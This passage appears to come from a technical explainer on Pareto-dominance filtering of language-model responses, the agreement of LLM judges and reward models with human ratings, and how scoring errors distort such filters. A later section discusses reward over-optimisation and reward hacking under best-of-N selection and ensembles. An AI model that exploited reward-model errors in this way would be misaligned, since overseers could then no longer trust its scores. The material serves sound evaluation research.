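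Whether GD²PO drops a response also depends on the rest of the group. If E had scored 0.5 on style instead of 0.3, the style average would be 0.62. C would then be below average on every dimension, and GD²PO would use it as a bad example, even though its own scores had not changed. When Xu and colleagues enlarged groups from 4 responses to 64, the filter's result changed for 16% of responses with two rewards and 27% with three. Adding responses to a group never changes whether one existing response dominates another.

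In the tool-calling run described earlier, which rewarded correct calls and longer reasoning, GD²PO filtered out 35,937 responses. About 23% of them contained exactly the right tool calls, and 88.42% either dominated or were dominated by at least one of the three other responses in their group. Since 45% dominated at least one other response, the discarded responses were useful as good examples as well as bad ones.

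GPDPO keeps the GD²PO update and adds a DPO-style loss, with a weight of 0.1, for every dominance pair that includes a discarded response. The reference model is the one that generated the current batch, so it changes during training. The added loss acts only on discarded responses. For the pair B and C, it would make C less likely and leave B to the main update. For A and E, it would make A more likely and E less likely.

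GPDPO had the highest accuracy on the 597-question API-Bank benchmark for both model sizes tested, with either two or three rewards. Its leads over the best rival in these four settings were 15, 3, 5 and 7 questions. Each lead came from one evaluation of one selected run, so the smaller ones could easily be chance. In the setting with the largest lead, the weight of 0.1 was the best of four that Xu and colleagues tried on the same benchmark. When they ranked responses by total reward instead of dominance, accuracy fell to 61.8%, slightly below the 62.5% for GD²PO without added pairs. This supports using only pairs on which the rewards agree, though it too comes from a single run.

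However, agreement between the rewards can mean very little. Ties account for 87.84% of the dominance pairs counted earlier, and more than half of all pairs differ only in the length of the reasoning. Training on pairs that differ only in length teaches the model to write longer reasoning, which is an improvement only if the developer wants length for its own sake.

### Writing a response that beats both

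When each of two responses is better on a different quality, a developer can also try to generate a third that is better than both. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, using datasets that label the better response separately for each quality. In BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions, the labels for helpfulness and harmlessness favour different responses in 53.83% of pairs. In HelpSteer, a dataset about general helpfulness, the labels conflict in 12% of pairs across three qualities and in 18% across five.

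A simple way to train on such a pair is to add up the DPO losses for the two qualities, with weights w and 1 − w. If z is the score of the more helpful response minus that of the more harmless one, the total is

$$-w\log\sigma(z) - (1-w)\log\sigma(-z),$$

which is lowest when σ(z) = w. With equal weights, that means z = 0, so the pair teaches the model to favour neither response. Li and colleagues trained models on equally large datasets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. More conflict led to worse results on both qualities, and at 90% one method barely improved on the model it started from. Removing conflicts had a drawback too, because the resulting models covered a narrower range of trade-offs.

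Their method, SIPO, replaces the conflict with new comparisons:

1. Train a separate model for each quality with DPO.
2. Generate new responses by mixing the models' predictions in different proportions.
3. Prompt the mixed models to criticise each new response and rewrite it.
4. Keep a rewritten response only if it scores higher than both originals on every quality.
5. Train each model to prefer the new response to both originals.

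In the coding example, A is more correct and B has better style, so neither dominates the other. A new answer at (1.0, 0.8, 0.9) would beat both on every dimension, and the model could learn from it without anyone deciding how to weigh correctness against style.

On both datasets, SIPO with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model achieved better combinations of the two qualities than the methods Li and colleagues compared it with. Removing the filter in step 4 hurt results more than removing the rewriting in step 3. Applying SIPO to pairs without conflicts did not improve results.

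The filter relies on the trained models' own implicit rewards, which can be wrong. Separate reward models scored the new HelpSteer responses higher on both qualities. They scored the new BeaverTails responses as safer, but on average 0.4 lower on helpfulness than the originals labelled as more helpful, so at least some of the new responses didn't beat both originals on both qualities. Some prompts may have no response that does. If someone asks for a stranger's home address, no answer can be more helpful to them than supplying it and also safer than refusing.

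### Fine-tuning on the best-scoring examples

In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use dominance to select good examples for the model to imitate, with no rejected responses. They want 11 versions of Llama 2 7B, each for a different balance between two qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They start by scoring a dataset of 160,000 prompts and responses and taking those that are nondominated in the whole dataset. If there are too few, they add the nondominated responses among the rest, and repeat until they have at least 550.

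Each version then trains on the 100 examples that best match its balance. If both scores run from 0 to 1 and the weights are w and 1 − w, these are the examples closest to the line from (1, 1) through (w, 1 − w). For weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the line passes through (0.8, 0.2), so any shortfall from 1 is mostly in the second score. A model can easily overfit 100 examples, so in a second stage three of the trained models answer 10,000 prompts, and each version trains on 50 of the best new answers.

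ParetoHqD took 56 GPU hours in total, compared with 132 for the best competing method, RiC, which trains on the whole dataset. ParetoHqD also had a higher hypervolume, at 0.75 against 0.63. For two qualities, hypervolume is the area of the region of points that at least one of the trained models dominates, so it increases with both higher scores and a wider range of trade-offs. About 7% of ParetoHqD's answers were broken, meaning they had fewer than five words or repeated a short phrase more than three times, compared with 42% of RiC's.

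Most of the reduction in broken answers seems to come from training on a small set of high-scoring examples. Training on the whole dataset gave 36% broken answers. When Gu and colleagues trained on the 100 examples with the highest weighted sums, the rate was 6.7%, against 6.1% with Pareto selection at the same stage. Pareto selection made a clearer difference to the variety of the resulting models, which were more alike with weighted sums because those often picked the same examples for different balances of the rewards.

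The method compares answers to different prompts, which is a weakness because scores from reward models trained on comparisons are meaningful only within a prompt. A routine answer to an easy question could therefore displace an excellent answer to a hard one.

### Training on the responses a person never sees

A response that isn't worth showing to a person may still be useful for training, so a developer can leave it out of the comparison but keep it in the training data. In the coding example, the user would compare B with D, and the model would train on their answer as well as on the pairs B over C and A over E.

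These additional pairs would soon outnumber the human answers. At the rates calculated earlier for five scores, eight candidates would yield an average of 1.75 such pairs per human comparison if the scores are independent, and about nine if their correlations are 0.5. The developer would probably have to give the automatic pairs a low weight, as Xu and colleagues do, to keep them from outweighing the user's choices. Neither they nor Yamashita and colleagues tested such a mixture with human labels, so the right weight is unknown.

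MPG-DPO would need changes to work this way because its judge scores only the two responses that the person sees. The judge could score all eight, which would quadruple the number of scores per prompt. Alternatively, the developer could train on the pairs for which the regression predicts a clear lead on every row, since the filter has already identified them.

The developer would also have to choose whether to take training pairs from Pareto dominance or from the learned cone. Under the coding user's cone, B beats A as well, so the model could learn the user's trade-off from many prompts without further questions. But a mistake in the cone would also affect the pairs from many prompts. After the mistaken click in the earlier example, D dominated all four other answers, so this one prompt would yield four training pairs in favour of code that fails half its tests. It would be safer to train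 only on Pareto-dominance pairs and use the cone only to decide what to ask the user.

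## How well automated scores agree with people

The filter removes the right responses only if the automated scores rank the responses to each prompt as people would on each reward dimension. A scorer can do well on the usual tests of agreement with people and still fail to rank responses this way.

### Ranking answers to the same prompt

The most common test counts how often a scorer picks the response that people prefer overall. On a benchmark of real human preferences, Liu and colleagues report 77.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model and 67.7% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model used as a judge. People may have preferred some of those responses for their accuracy and others for their layout, so these results do not show whether a separate score for correctness or style would be right.

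Developers of benchmarks often report how well their scores correlate with human rankings of whole models. Averaging over hundreds of prompts cancels many mistakes on single answers, so a ranking of models can look stable even when individual verdicts are erratic. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four language-model judges give an overall verdict and five separate scores for each comparison in Arena-Hard, then checked how well the scores explained the verdicts. Depending on the judge, the scores left between 26% and 90% of the variation unexplained. After the benchmark's usual procedure turned the verdicts into a ranking of models, the scores explained more than 99% of the variation.

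A judge's scores can also match people's because both are high for easy prompts and low for hard ones. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) separates this from the ability to rank answers to one prompt. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Across all answers, its scores had a 0.47 correlation with the dataset's reference scores. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores, so differences between answers to the same prompt contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47.

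GPT-5 picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice. It used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. When neither GPT-5 nor the reference had a tie, they agreed on the better answer 67.6% of the time.

GPT-5 did better when it compared two answers directly than when it scored each one separately. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and accuracy rose from 60.5% to 80.6%, counting a tie as half right. Where the scores were tied but the reference favoured one answer, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could often tell apart answers that it had scored equally. The gain was less consistent in stricter tests with four answers. Direct comparison also requires more judgments, 140 instead of 40 for eight candidates and five dimensions, and the results can form a cycle in which each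 of three responses beats the next.

Landesberg measures overall quality, not separate dimensions, and takes the reference scores as given, so the figures are only an indirect guide to how well GPT-5 would agree with people. Some of the four answers also came from different models, whereas eight answers from one model may be harder to rank because they are more alike. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found a similar problem when comparing whole models. Among ten frontier models, differences between the models accounted for only 1.9 to 4.2% of the variance in judges' scores on three of four sets of test items.

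### Measures of agreement and their ceiling

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs on which a scorer and a person pick the same response. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. If a judge ranked the five coding answers correctly on style except for swapping B and D, it would get nine of the ten pairs right, for a tau of 0.8. Spearman's correlation, which compares positions in the two rankings, would be 0.9.

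These measures do not detect a judge that is uniformly harsh. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 977 Portuguese exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. When one judge scores all the candidates, uniform harshness does not affect a Pareto or cone filter, because it lowers every score by the same amount. It does affect a safety floor, as well as any comparison that combines scores from different versions of a judge. Marks from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 133 points lower on average than those from Sonnet 4.5. If a provider updated the judge during training, MPG-DPO's regression would learn from scores on two different scales.

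For labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", raters can agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. If two raters each call 95% of answers safe, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16. Weighted kappa treats a one-point disagreement as less serious than a three-point disagreement, and Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for chance agreement with any number of raters.

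People disagree with each other too, which limits how well any scorer can agree with them. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, three people and three language-model judges rated the same 300 items. The average correlation was 0.71 between two people, 0.83 between two judges and about 0.65 between a judge and a person. The judges were therefore slightly worse than another person at predicting someone's ratings, even though they agreed more closely with each other than people did.

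A scorer can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make many mistakes. Suppose two people agree on 70% of pairs, and each independently picks the better response with the same probability. That probability must be about 82%, since 0.82² + 0.18² is roughly 0.70. A perfect scorer would then agree with one person 82% of the time. A scorer that agreed 75% of the time would exceed the 70% agreement between people but fall short of a perfect scorer. Comparing a scorer with the majority view of several people gives a better estimate of its accuracy, provided the people do not share the same bias.

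### Correctness

Unit tests can pass incorrect programs and fail correct ones, even though style doesn't affect their results. A program that fails on 5% of possible inputs has a 60% chance of passing ten tests drawn at random. A correct program can fail if a test expects results in alphabetical order when the user never asked for that. A developer who checks a test suite should count these two kinds of error separately, because a single agreement figure doesn't show which is more common.

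Language models have become much better at judging correctness, mostly on problems they can work through. In JudgeBench, a scorer chooses between two answers to a difficult problem, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows the accuracies, in percent, that Liu and colleagues reported in 2025.

| Scorer | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 |
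| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 |

GPT-4o scored close to chance on knowledge and reasoning. o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, got every coding pair right but missed a third of the knowledge pairs, perhaps because reasoning does not supply missing facts. The Skywork model, which returns only a number, did better on knowledge and worse on reasoning and coding.

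RewardBench 2, where a scorer has to pick the best of several responses, shows similar differences between tasks. The same Skywork model scored 84.6% on factual accuracy and 77.6% on mathematics, but 66.2% on whether a response follows precise instructions. Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7%, 74.9% and 41.9% on the same three tasks. A scorer with one overall accuracy figure for "correctness" can therefore be much less accurate on some of the prompts a developer cares about than on others.

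Splitting a judgment into specific checks can help a model judge agree with human experts almost as well as they agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts labelled 135 submissions. GPT-5.4-mini judged the submissions' validity on 892 separate checks and agreed with the experts' combined labels 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. The average kappa between two experts was 0.87. The judge's raw agreement is the same as in the safety example above, but its kappa is far higher because the labels were more evenly balanced.

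People are not always a reliable standard for correctness. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of collecting human labels for a reward model. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had guidelines and task descriptions, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and other tools, and had to check facts and have code run. If a developer tests a correctness score against quick human opinions, the result may therefore reflect the annotators' mistakes.

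### Style, and its effect on other scores

Style has no answer key, so agreement with people is the main evidence. Sunkavalli also had 11 models mark 1,400 English essays that two trained raters had already marked. Across the four sets of essays, the best model's marks had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.69 with the first rater's, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for the second rater's marks. On one set, the best model agreed with the first rater more closely than the second rater did (0.69 against 0.62). These marks cover content as well as style, and student essays differ from chatbot answers. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) looked at separate criteria for graduate students' academic writing. People almost always agreed with each other more than they agreed with language models, though the models came relatively close on grammar and academic vocabulary.

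Agreement can be much lower when taste matters more. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people rated work that participants had produced with AI help, without knowing which model the participants had used or the automated judge's scores. The judge's correlation with the average human rating was 0.575 for generated images, but 0.171 for outreach messages and 0.156 for invented acronyms. A style score that agreed with people as weakly as those last two would be of very little use in a filter.

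*Play Favorites* (2025) found that automated judges' scores correlated more strongly with human ratings on qualities where people agreed more with each other. It attributes part of this pattern to heavily skewed ratings for qualities such as conciseness. If almost every answer gets the same mark, there is little variation to correlate. A low correlation can therefore mean that the judge is poor, that people disagree, or that the answers hardly differ.

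Style causes a different problem when it affects scores meant to measure something else. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model prefers a correct response to an incorrect one under three conditions. In the easy condition, the correct response has more elaborate formatting and detail. In the normal condition, the two have the same style, and in the hard condition, the incorrect one is more elaborate. The table shows Liu and colleagues' accuracy figures in percent.

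| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 27B (first generation) | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The first-generation Skywork model chose the wrong answer more often than the right one when the wrong answer looked better. The best of these new models makes this mistake much less often, but its error rate still rises from 5% to 13.5% when style favours the wrong answer. The developer reported these figures for its own models, so an independent test would be more convincing.

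Since 2024, the AlpacaEval benchmark has corrected each model's overall win rate for length by estimating how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the other model's. A filter would need a correction for each response, which is harder because extra information sometimes makes a longer answer better.

People are also influenced by an answer's surface form, so agreement with them does not prove that an automated judge assesses content. A judge could agree with them fairly often by counting words and citations. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, built a predictor that uses only the surface form of two answers. It reproduced 55 to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in the MT-Bench benchmark. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators also favoured dense answers with many references,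 whether or not the references were relevant or credible.

Chen and colleagues therefore test judges by editing responses instead. A judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit changes only the presentation, and should change when a small edit alters the quality being judged. A developer can test a correctness score the same way, by reformatting a coding answer without changing its content, then breaking one line of the code without changing how the answer looks.

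Judges that compare two answers can also favour one because it comes first or second. Judges that score one answer at a time avoid this bias. Landesberg got fewer ties with direct comparison, but developers who use it have to run each pair in both orders or randomise the order.

### Safety

Safety scores look very accurate on some benchmarks and less accurate on others. The Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 96.7% on the safety part of RewardBench 2 and 82.8% on the harmlessness part of RMB, another reward-model benchmark. GPT-4o scored 68.2% on the RMB test. A high score can also be misleading, because a scorer that always favours refusals will do well on a benchmark where refusing is the right response to most prompts. That scorer would mark down a good answer to a question that only sounds dangerous.

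In the coding example, a careful answer might include a test with a malicious customer name to show that the function does not delete the database. A safety scorer that penalizes the attack string could score this answer below one with no protection. To detect such mistakes, a developer needs pairs in which the safer response contains the more alarming words. Scores also change with wording that hardly matters, as they did for Vu and colleagues' two refusals to reveal an address.

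*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared many judge designs, with different models and prompts, against human ratings of toxicity and sentiment. On a scale from 1 to 7, 97% of the designs had an average error per answer of more than half a point for toxicity, compared with 3% for sentiment. Only 20% of the designs were biased by more than 0.2 points on toxicity, so for most designs the errors ran in both directions. Such errors largely cancel in an average over a whole dataset, but not when a filter compares two answers.

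In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 70B rate the responses in about 70,000 pairs on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination and respecting privacy. They measured each rule's accuracy by how often the response that people had preferred got the higher rating. They also calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is highest when all marks are equally common. Rules with higher entropy tended to be less accurate, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.96 in the two datasets the pairs came from.

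Li and colleagues suggest that widely spread ratings resemble random guessing. This can't be the whole explanation, because a rule that gave every response the same score would have zero entropy and be useless for ranking. People also chose the better response overall rather than judging each rule separately, so a privacy score could be perfectly accurate and still predict few of their choices if privacy mattered in few of the pairs. For a filter, it matters more that a rule's ratings are accurate than that they predict the overall choice.

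Using several language models as judges does not guarantee agreement with people either. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, language-model judges agreed closely when scoring defence but much less when scoring harm. The framework requires separate validation by people. Judges can make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same model family. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them, after removing differences in how they used the scale. Three judges from one family therefore provide less evidence than three independent judges would.

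Some judges gave no safety score at all. Feuer and colleagues found more missing or unusable scores for safety than for other criteria, particularly from GPT-3.5. A developer has to decide how the filter handles "not applicable". Treating it as a zero would make the response look unsafe, while dropping safety for that prompt would mean filtering on the remaining scores.

### Whether judges keep the dimensions apart

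Even if each score agrees reasonably well with people, the scores may all reflect one general impression of the response. Psychologists call this the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces the idea to Thorndike's 1920 work on human ratings, and has its judges assess criteria separately to avoid the effect.

By 2024, researchers were scoring each quality of an answer separately, with methods such as FLASK, which rates individual skills, and open judges such as Prometheus 2, which MPG-DPO uses. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) applied factor analysis to 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o on five criteria. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations between many scores. Correctness, completeness and style all depended mainly on the same factor, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81. Safety and conciseness had loadings near zero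 on that factor. Together, the published loadings imply correlations of 0.81 to 0.90 between correctness, completeness and style.

Feuer and colleagues, using four judges, found even higher correlations between criteria, above 0.93 for most pairs, though conciseness again correlated less with the others. *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation* (2026) reports the same pattern for Llama 3, which ranked summaries of Java code on five criteria. Four of the criteria had correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 with the overall ranking, but the correlation for conciseness was only 0.40.

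A judge's scores for different criteria can be highly correlated even if the judge doesn't confuse the criteria. Strong programmers may write code that is both correct and readable, so accurate scores for the two would rise together. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), human scores for separate aspects of language learners' essays were closely related to the human overall scores. A language model's overall score sometimes predicted the human score for an aspect better than the model's score for that aspect did. This could happen because the aspects tend to go together, because an overall impression influences the score for each aspect (a halo effect), or both.

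A comparison with human raters helps to separate the explanations. On the Portuguese essays, the average correlation between the five marks ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for Sunkavalli's judges, and was 0.64 for the human marks. Sunkavalli then estimated how much of the correlation remained after a statistical model had accounted for the quality of each essay and the severity of each rater. For two sets of English essays, judges and trained raters had used the same criteria:

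| Essays | Range across judges | Median judge | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

By this measure, most of the judges kept the criteria apart better than the trained raters did. The result is fragile, though, because the comparison Sunkavalli had planned, between Portuguese essays marked by judges and English ones marked by people, gave the opposite result. The same human raters also had much lower values, between 0.00 and 0.26, when the model was fitted to their marks alone. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. The human evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* also merged several criteria into a few general impressions, so separate scores from people would not necessarily solve the problem.

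Asking about one criterion at a time seems to help. When Sunkavalli's six cheaper judges scored each criterion in a separate call, the median halo on the Portuguese essays fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Feuer and colleagues did the same on Arena-Hard, where the scores changed considerably but the model rankings stayed much the same. They conclude that scoring everything at once was not the cause of the problem. Separate calls may reduce the spillover between scores without removing a bias that affects every call, such as a preference for long answers.

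*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, a 2024 study of language-model evaluators, proposes a more direct test, which is to damage a text in a way that should affect only certain criteria and check whether the scores on the other criteria also fall. For example, a developer could add distracting comments to a working program and see whether its correctness score drops. Unlike a correlation, this test can show whether scores move together because the evaluator confuses the criteria or because the qualities really do go together.

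### When five scores repeat one impression

The number of scores can greatly overstate how much they reveal. One measure of this is the participation ratio, which *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies to the ratings of several people. For d scores, it can be written as

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{d^2}{\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}^2},$$

where r_ij is the correlation between scores i and j, and the sum includes each score's correlation of 1 with itself. Five unrelated scores give a value of 5, and five copies of one score give a value of 1. The correlations implied by GPT-4o's loadings give about 2.5. MPG-DPO scores conciseness and four other qualities. If those four had correlations of 0.85 with each other and −0.2 with conciseness, the value would be 1.8.

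When several scores reflect the same overall impression, their agreement is weak evidence that a response is better. Suppose each of five scores has a 30% chance of ranking the worse of two responses higher. All five would do so in about 0.2% of pairs if their errors were independent, but in 30% of pairs if they all reflected the same impression.

A halo also changes which responses dominate. Suppose a judge scored the coding answers on all three dimensions, correctness included, and each score was a mixture of the true score and the answer's average over the dimensions. A's average is 0.70 and B's is 0.77. If the average makes up 70% of the mixture, the scores are:

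| Response | Correctness | Style | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

B now appears to dominate A, although A passes more tests. This happens whenever the average makes up more than 60% of the mixture. A halo of this kind makes a filter remove more responses, as expected from the earlier argument about correlated scores, but the extra removals are all mistakes. A response that truly dominates another also has a higher average, so it still dominates after the mixing. More scores from the same judge would not help, because the error is not random.

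As the scores increasingly reflect a general impression of each response, the filter becomes a ranking by average score. That average is a weighted sum with equal weights, and the developer had wanted to avoid choosing weights. In the coding example, unit tests keep the general impression from affecting the correctness score, because a program's test results do not depend on how readable it is. A would keep its lead on correctness, so B could not remove A.

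## What scoring errors do to the filter, and how to limit the damage

Random noise, a missing dimension and a bias shared by every score can each make the filter discard a response that the user would have chosen. Repeating the scoring reduces only the random noise.

### Random noise

Suppose a rival is far ahead of a response on style and safety, but the response is truly 0.1 better on correctness. If the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the difference between the two correctness scores has a standard deviation of 0.14 (0.1 times √2). About 24% of the time, that error puts the rival ahead on correctness too, and the filter wrongly discards the response.

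Any one rival can remove the response, so the chance of a wrongful discard is 61% with seven such rivals and 74% with 15. The chance with seven would be 85% if the comparisons were independent, but they all use the same score for the response at risk.

A developer can remove a response only when another response beats it by some margin on every dimension, or can score each response several times and average the results. B leads C by 0.1 on all three dimensions, and the last column of the table shows how often B correctly removes C.

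| Rule | Wrongful discard, one rival | Wrongful discard, seven rivals | B removes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score, no margin | 24% | 61% | 44% |
| One score, margin of 0.1 | 8% | 29% | 13% |
| One score, margin of 0.2 | 2% | 8% | 1% |
| Average of four scores, no margin | 8% | 29% | 78% |

A margin prevents mistaken removals mostly by preventing removals in general, including correct ones. Averaging four scores for each response on each dimension protects the good response as well as a margin of 0.1 does, and it also removes C more often. With eight candidates and five dimensions, this takes 160 scores per prompt instead of 40. Averaging doesn't help if a reward model gives the same response the same score every time, and it helps with unit tests only if each run uses a newly drawn set.

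The confidence widths in MPG-DPO act as a margin that shrinks as scores accumulate. Zhang and colleagues tested the filter with these widths but not without them, so their results do not show how much the margin contributes.

### A quality that nobody scored

Suppose another coding answer, H, scores (0.8, 0.6, 0.8) and is the only one that works with the database library the user has installed. B has the same correctness and safety scores and better style, so it dominates H. The filter therefore discards the answer the user needs, even though all the scores are accurate. The user then compares B with D, and choosing either one gives no information about libraries.

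If an unscored quality is unrelated to the scored ones, the response that is best on it is no more likely to survive than any other. With eight candidates and three independent scores, the filter discards it 44% of the time. Scoring the missing quality would guarantee that this response survives a Pareto filter if it is the sole top scorer on that quality, but each added dimension also leaves more responses for people to compare.

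If the user were shown H and chose it over B, MPG-DPO would record a loss of 0.1 on style as a preferred direction, and only the safety row would remain, as after the mistaken click. Here the user's choice would be right, but the scores could not represent the reason for it. Developers who see people choose lower-scoring responses should therefore ask them why before updating the cone.

### A bias that every score shares

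Suppose a short answer is truly better than a long one by 0.05 on each of three dimensions, but every scorer adds 0.1 to the long answer for its length. The long answer then appears to lead by 0.05 on every dimension. With the same random noise as before, the filter removes the short answer 26% of the time. This rises to 44% if the developer averages four scores per dimension and 78% with 16, because averaging reduces the random errors that sometimes kept the short answer from being removed.

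The filter's confidence bounds don't help either, because they only account for errors that average zero. A fixed margin of 0.1 would keep the short answer once the noise had averaged out, but only because the apparent lead is smaller than that.

If the scores favor longer answers, adding automatic dominance pairs to the training data teaches the model directly that longer answers are better. Training only on human choices limits this effect, because people can still prefer the shorter answer even though the bias determines which answers they compare.

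### More candidates, more lucky scores

Sampling more candidates makes it more likely that one of them has a score far above its true quality. If eight responses are equally good and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score overstates the quality of its response by 0.14 on average. With 64 responses, the overstatement is 0.23. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

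Researchers first studied the problem as reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), among others, ran simulations comparing a learned reward with a "true" one and found that optimising the learned reward far enough made the true reward fall. Most later work on choosing among many responses concerns best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and returns the one with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) attributes its failures to errors on the rare responses with extreme scores, which are the ones best-of-N selects.

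*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out when more candidates help. With 64 candidates, about half of winners come from the top 1% of the score distribution, so a scorer's average accuracy matters much less than its accuracy there. If the errors are normally distributed with the same spread for good and bad responses, larger pools keep helping. If extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the benefit can level off or eventually disappear, leaving the winner no better than a random response. Larger pools can also do harm when errors are normal but have a wider spread for bad responses than for good ones, because a very high score then probably belongs to a bad response.

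They also tested 13 reward models on five tasks with known correct answers and 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 pairings of model and task, responses in the top eighth by score were correct at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of Python problems. For three of the reward models, picking the top-scoring program out of 32 lowered the share of correct programs by 8 to 17 percentage points compared with a random choice. These reward models rated code without running it, so scores from unit tests are worth using in the coding example.

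Even when selection helps, a weak judge may capture little of the possible gain. In Landesberg's best-of-four test, choosing responses by GPT-5's scores achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

Overestimated scores are less likely to decide the final choice with a dominance filter than with best-of-N, because people still choose among the survivors. One lucky score can keep a poor response in the pool, but a person can then reject it. The greater danger is that the lucky score makes the poor response appear to dominate a good one, which the filter then removes. A larger pool contains more responses that could displace a good one this way. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless got better results with larger pools, up to 16 responses, so in their setting the benefit of more choice apparently outweighed the harm from more errors.

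### Tested remedies for best-of-N

The simplest remedy is to sample fewer candidates. Gui and colleagues used half of their labelled data to choose a limit on the number of candidates for each combination of task and reward model, and tested it on the other half. On the six problem combinations, the limits raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points compared with always sampling 32, but the average gain over all 65 combinations was less than one point. Choosing randomly among the high-scoring responses, with a higher chance of picking those that scored higher, worked about as well. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that a similar rule helped only modestly.

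*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses, on the theory that reward models are more likely to misjudge responses unlike their training data. As the number of candidates grew, ordinary best-of-N improved and then got worse, while the pessimistic version kept improving. A dominance filter that lowered scores in the same way would discard unusual answers more readily. It should instead use a pessimistic estimate of how far a rival outscores the response it might discard, as MPG-DPO does with lower confidence bounds.

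### Several judges with the same blind spot

Another defence is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models whose seeds differed from the start of training picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

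Averaging five such models helped. In a summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the summaries chosen by the average higher than the original model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for summaries chosen by a single reward model. Averaging models that shared their early training and differed only in the final stage gave 87.3%.

Ensembles helped much less with errors that all members shared. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, summaries were twice as long. In a chat task, about half the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Every ensemble member rewarded these habits. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure when several language models supplied the reward for mathematical problems. Their combined reward was smoother than a single model's, but it kept rising after accuracy began to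 fall.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measure how much independent information an ensemble provides. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as reliable as the mean of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In their test with real reward models, four were worth about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than two.

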